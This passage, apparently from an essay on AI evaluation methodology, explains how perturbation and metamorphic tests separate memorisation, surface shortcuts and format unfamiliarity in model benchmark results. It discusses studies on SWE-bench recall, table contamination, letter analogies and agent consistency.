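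They conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of grading. Better grading did remove most of the variation in the average score, but many individual answers still changed. When people judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts, the verdict changed at least once on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a harder science benchmark. The models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

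Scaffold faults take longer to find because the agent has to run again. Repeating the test in a second scaffold helps, since robustness rankings in *A Jagged Frontier* changed with the scaffold.

### Memory of public code

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public, so models may have seen both in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models a task's identifier and fragments of its description, but no access to the code. For every model, experts found signs of recall, such as the name of an affected file, on more than 65% of tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix or its tests. The models may have guessed some of the file names, but exact lines of a fix are harder to guess.

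They then altered the tasks in four ways: rewording the bug report, renaming the project's own files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bug. For renaming, a translator showed the agent the new names and converted its commands back to the original ones. After reordering or rewriting, the bug had to remain and all tests that had passed before had to still pass.

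| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

(Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.) Renaming did the most harm, and rewording the report did almost none.

Chen and colleagues tried all four changes on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27% with or without them. The number of steps rose by 8%, compared with 76% on the public tasks. If the altered code were simply harder to work with, scores should have fallen on these new bugs too.

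Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the fresh tasks were much harder and only one model attempted them. It solved 19 (17.27%). If it had lost the same share of its successes as on the public benchmark, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that run-to-run variation could hide. Some new names also seem less informative than the old ones. `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`, which would slow down a programmer who had never seen the project.

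*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in Java. The models received one faulty function and had no tools. The study applied nine kinds of ordinary edit to the code, such as replacing a variable name with a synonym or a "for" loop with a "while" loop. On Defects4J, an old and widely used set of bugs, seven models' success rates fell by 4 to 16 points. On the newer GitBug-Java, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o showed no drop, and GPT-4o-mini's drop of 8.7 points wasn't significant.

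The comparison on the newer set uses only 15 to 37 bugs per model. They all date from January to October 2023, so they may have been in some models' training data, which for GPT-4o runs to October 2023. The averages also include only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code, which exaggerates the drop. If a model fixes a bug 10% of the time, its average will be about 15% across the sets of ten attempts that include at least one fix, but 10% on a rerun. This selection could explain much of StarCoder2's drop from 13.9% to 6.1%, but little of Claude's from 77.3% to 72.4%.

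For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues also had a measure of how predictable the original code was. The *negative log-likelihood* of a token $x_i$, given the text before it, is

$$\text{NLL}(x_i) = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A low average means the model predicts the code well, as it would if the code had been in its training data. When the bugs were sorted into five groups by this measure, all four models' performance dropped most in the group with the most predictable code.

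That links the losses to a sign of memorisation but doesn't prove that memorisation caused them. Plain, conventional code is predictable even when a model hasn't memorised it, and it may be easier to repair. Success rates had the most room to fall on bugs that a model usually fixed, and those bugs did show the largest drops. For three of the models, the loss also rose again in the least predictable group, which fits unfamiliarity with the code better than memorisation. The reported correlations between predictability and loss, from 0.17 to 0.40, leave out this reversal because they cover only the more predictable half of the bugs.

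Searching for copied fixes is a weaker test of memorization than changing the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' patches with the reference solutions to its own tasks and found no cluster of near-copies, but an agent could still remember which file contains a bug and write its own repair.

### Four versions of a memorised table

Public tables raise the same problem. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model already knows a dataset, using two kinds of multiple-choice question. In a *completion* question, the model sees a row with about 20% of its columns hidden and picks the missing values from five options. In an *existence* question, it picks the one real row out of five. The researchers asked about the same rows and columns in four versions of each dataset. The table shows how the first row of the sales table would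 look in each version.

| Version | First row | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Region = North, Revenue = 120 | everything | nothing |
| Resampled | Region = South, Revenue = 120 (one possible draw) | names, and how common each value is in its column | links between values in the same row |
| Obfuscated | f1 = c0, f2 = 120 | numbers, and links within rows | the meaning of column names and categories |
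| Value-swapped | Region = South, Revenue = 60 | names, and the pattern of links within rows | the original values |

A program resamples a table by drawing each column's values independently. It swaps values by consistently replacing each category with another and each number $x$ with $\min + \max - x$, so 120 in the sales table becomes 60 + 120 − 120 = 60. The prompt names the dataset in every version except the obfuscated one.

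Silvestri and colleagues call a dataset contaminated for a model if the model does significantly better than random guessing on the real version. Four of eight public datasets met this standard for most or all of the six models in the published results, and a synthetic table that no model could have seen did not. These are Llama-70B's scores on the completion questions for the four datasets, where guessing would give 20%:

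| Dataset | Real | Resampled | Obfuscated | Value-swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 72% | 57% | 19% | 23% |
| Credit (card defaults) | 39% | 23% | 68% | 32% |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 53% | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Titanic (passengers) | 57% | 54% | 28% | 12% |

Beating random guesses is weak evidence of prior exposure. One example question describes a person with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week. Only one option gives a professional occupation, with an age of 39, while three of the others give jobs in farming or fishing. Anyone could guess sensibly without having seen the data. On the census table, no model significantly beat the two baselines based on how common each value is. Llama-70B's high score on the obfuscated credit table can't come from recognising names, because that version has none.

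The Iris results are more convincing. Scores fell close to chance when resampling broke the links within rows. An older test gives a model some rows and asks for the next one. In that test, Qwen-32B reproduced 182 of 250 Iris rows exactly, but no model copied any rows from the census table.

Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that a model has never seen a table, or how much exposure raises its score on other tasks. The comparison also shows why a perturbation test that replaces headers with meaningless codes is hard to interpret. The score could drop because the model no longer recognises the table or because it no longer knows what the columns mean.

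### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

Testing people on both versions of a task helps show whether the change made it harder. Researchers did this in a dispute over letter puzzles, where the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. *Response* (2023), by Hodel and West, introduced a shuffled alphabet and used people's results to confirm that the new puzzles were valid. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that people still did well on simple puzzles with altered alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. On complex puzzles, both people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet.

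People's steady scores suggest that the simple puzzles had not become harder in general, but they could still be harder for a model. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the models had trouble finding a letter's position in a shuffled list, not with the analogy itself. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could run code to find the positions. However, that version also reasoned step by step, while the version without code was told to give only the answer, so either change could explain the improvement. All these models are far behind current ones, but the same problem remains: a comparison with people can't establish the cause of a drop on its own.

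There is less evidence about unfamiliar formats. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier studies in which worked examples made models less sensitive to prompt changes. Examples can also clarify what output the grader accepts, as they probably did in Kohita's test of joins. To isolate the effect of format, the tester should include an example with both versions of the task and vary only the example's format.

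### An experiment on the sales table

Suppose the sales table belongs to a public benchmark with hundreds of similar tables, and an agent's score falls when the headers are changed to "rEGION" and "rEVENUE". After checking the grader and the scaffold, the tester can run four more tests to distinguish between three possible causes of the drop, which are memory, a shortcut tied to the exact spelling, and trouble with an unfamiliar format. Three of the tests use fresh tables, which have the same structure and questions but have never been published. The fourth puts new values in the public tables.

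| Test | Memorised items | Spelling shortcut | Unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tables, "rEGION" | drop | drop | drop |
| Fresh tables, "rEGION" | no drop | drop | drop |
| Fresh tables, "region" | no drop | drop | little or no drop |
| Fresh tables, "rEGION", after an example | no drop | drop | smaller drop |
| Public tables, usual headers, new values | drop, often with the old answer | no drop | no drop |

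Lower-case headers are common in data files, so they should cause trouble only for an agent that relies on the exact header "Region". The worked example should show a different table with odd capitals and its answer, but no code. Otherwise the agent could copy code that ignores case, which would also remove its reliance on the exact header.

The last test is necessary because an agent that still recognises the table could answer 180 whatever the headers look like. The tester could change the first North sale from 120 to 150 and the first South sale from 80 to 90. North then totals 210 and South 190, so an answer of 180 suggests the agent remembered it. The South sale has to change too because South's original total is also 180.

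The public and fresh tables must be equally difficult, but the tester can't check this with the agent's scores, since memory would raise them on the public set. It is safer to generate both sets by the same rules and have people try a sample. The experiment also needs more tasks than a single perturbation test because it compares two drops, each with its own noise. With ten runs of each version, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 220 tables in each set, twice the number in the earlier example with evenly spread harm.

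### When surface cues are evidence

If the experiment points to a shortcut, whether that is a fault depends on the fourth premise, that a solver who understood the task would be unaffected by the change. Column names and positions often carry information. Identifiers tend to be on the left, totals at the bottom, and dated rows in order. A sensible solver may use these conventions when a file is unclear.

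For example, a sales file might have two columns headed "Revenue", one for preliminary figures and one for final figures, with nothing to show which is which. If the final figures are on the left in 80% of such files, a solver that needs them and always picks the left column will be right 80% of the time. If a tester randomizes the column order, that falls to 50%, and no other way of choosing would do better, so the solver loses 30 points without having misunderstood anything.

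If the file also has a note that identifies the final column, a solver that reads the note can be right every time in either order. A 30-point drop would then mean that the agent, when asked for the final revenue, picked the wrong column because of its position, despite the note. That is a good reason to call the agent brittle. A benchmark whose files all follow the usual layout would not reveal this habit.

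Relying on a cue is most clearly reasonable inference when the agent uses it to decide where to look and then checks what it finds. Chen and colleagues describe an agent working on a bug in the web framework Django. It searched for the framework's usual method name and soon found the faulty code. With the names changed, it explored much more of the project and took 217 actions instead of 37, but submitted the same patch. An experienced Django programmer would probably search by name too.

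A drop therefore indicates brittleness more strongly when the task contains decisive evidence that the agent could easily have checked. Without such evidence, the agent should at least state its assumption, such as that the left column is final. Agents may rarely do this, since in most of the 30 failures that Xu and colleagues audited, the agent expressed no doubt. A grader can also mark a defensible answer wrong. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers to the letter puzzles followed a valid alternative rule, as did 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

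### Consistently wrong

An agent can also misunderstand the task and show no drop, because satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, as Zheng and colleagues note in their survey of metamorphic testing. Suppose an agent always reports 10 more than the true North total. If the true total is 180, the agent answers 190 both before and after the rows are shuffled, and 191 after a North sale is raised by 1. Its answers satisfy both relations even though they are all wrong.

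Repeated runs have the same limitation. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs on a question, it was right 82 to 87% of the time, compared with 41 to 65% when it followed four or more. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, though part of the gap exists because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers.

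But on 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent behaved consistently and its most common answer was wrong. These consistent errors made up 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, and 25% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by no more than 2 points. Some of the consistent errors came from the grader, which rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". In a hand check of consistent errors on the hardest questions, about 30% were mismatches of this kind.

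*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) also found that stable behaviour was a poor guide to correctness. On 21 of 94 questions, the agent gave the same answer in at least 60% of its runs but had a success rate of 20% or less. A perturbation test should list such tasks separately, because the conditional failure rate counts only tasks that the agent solved in their original form.
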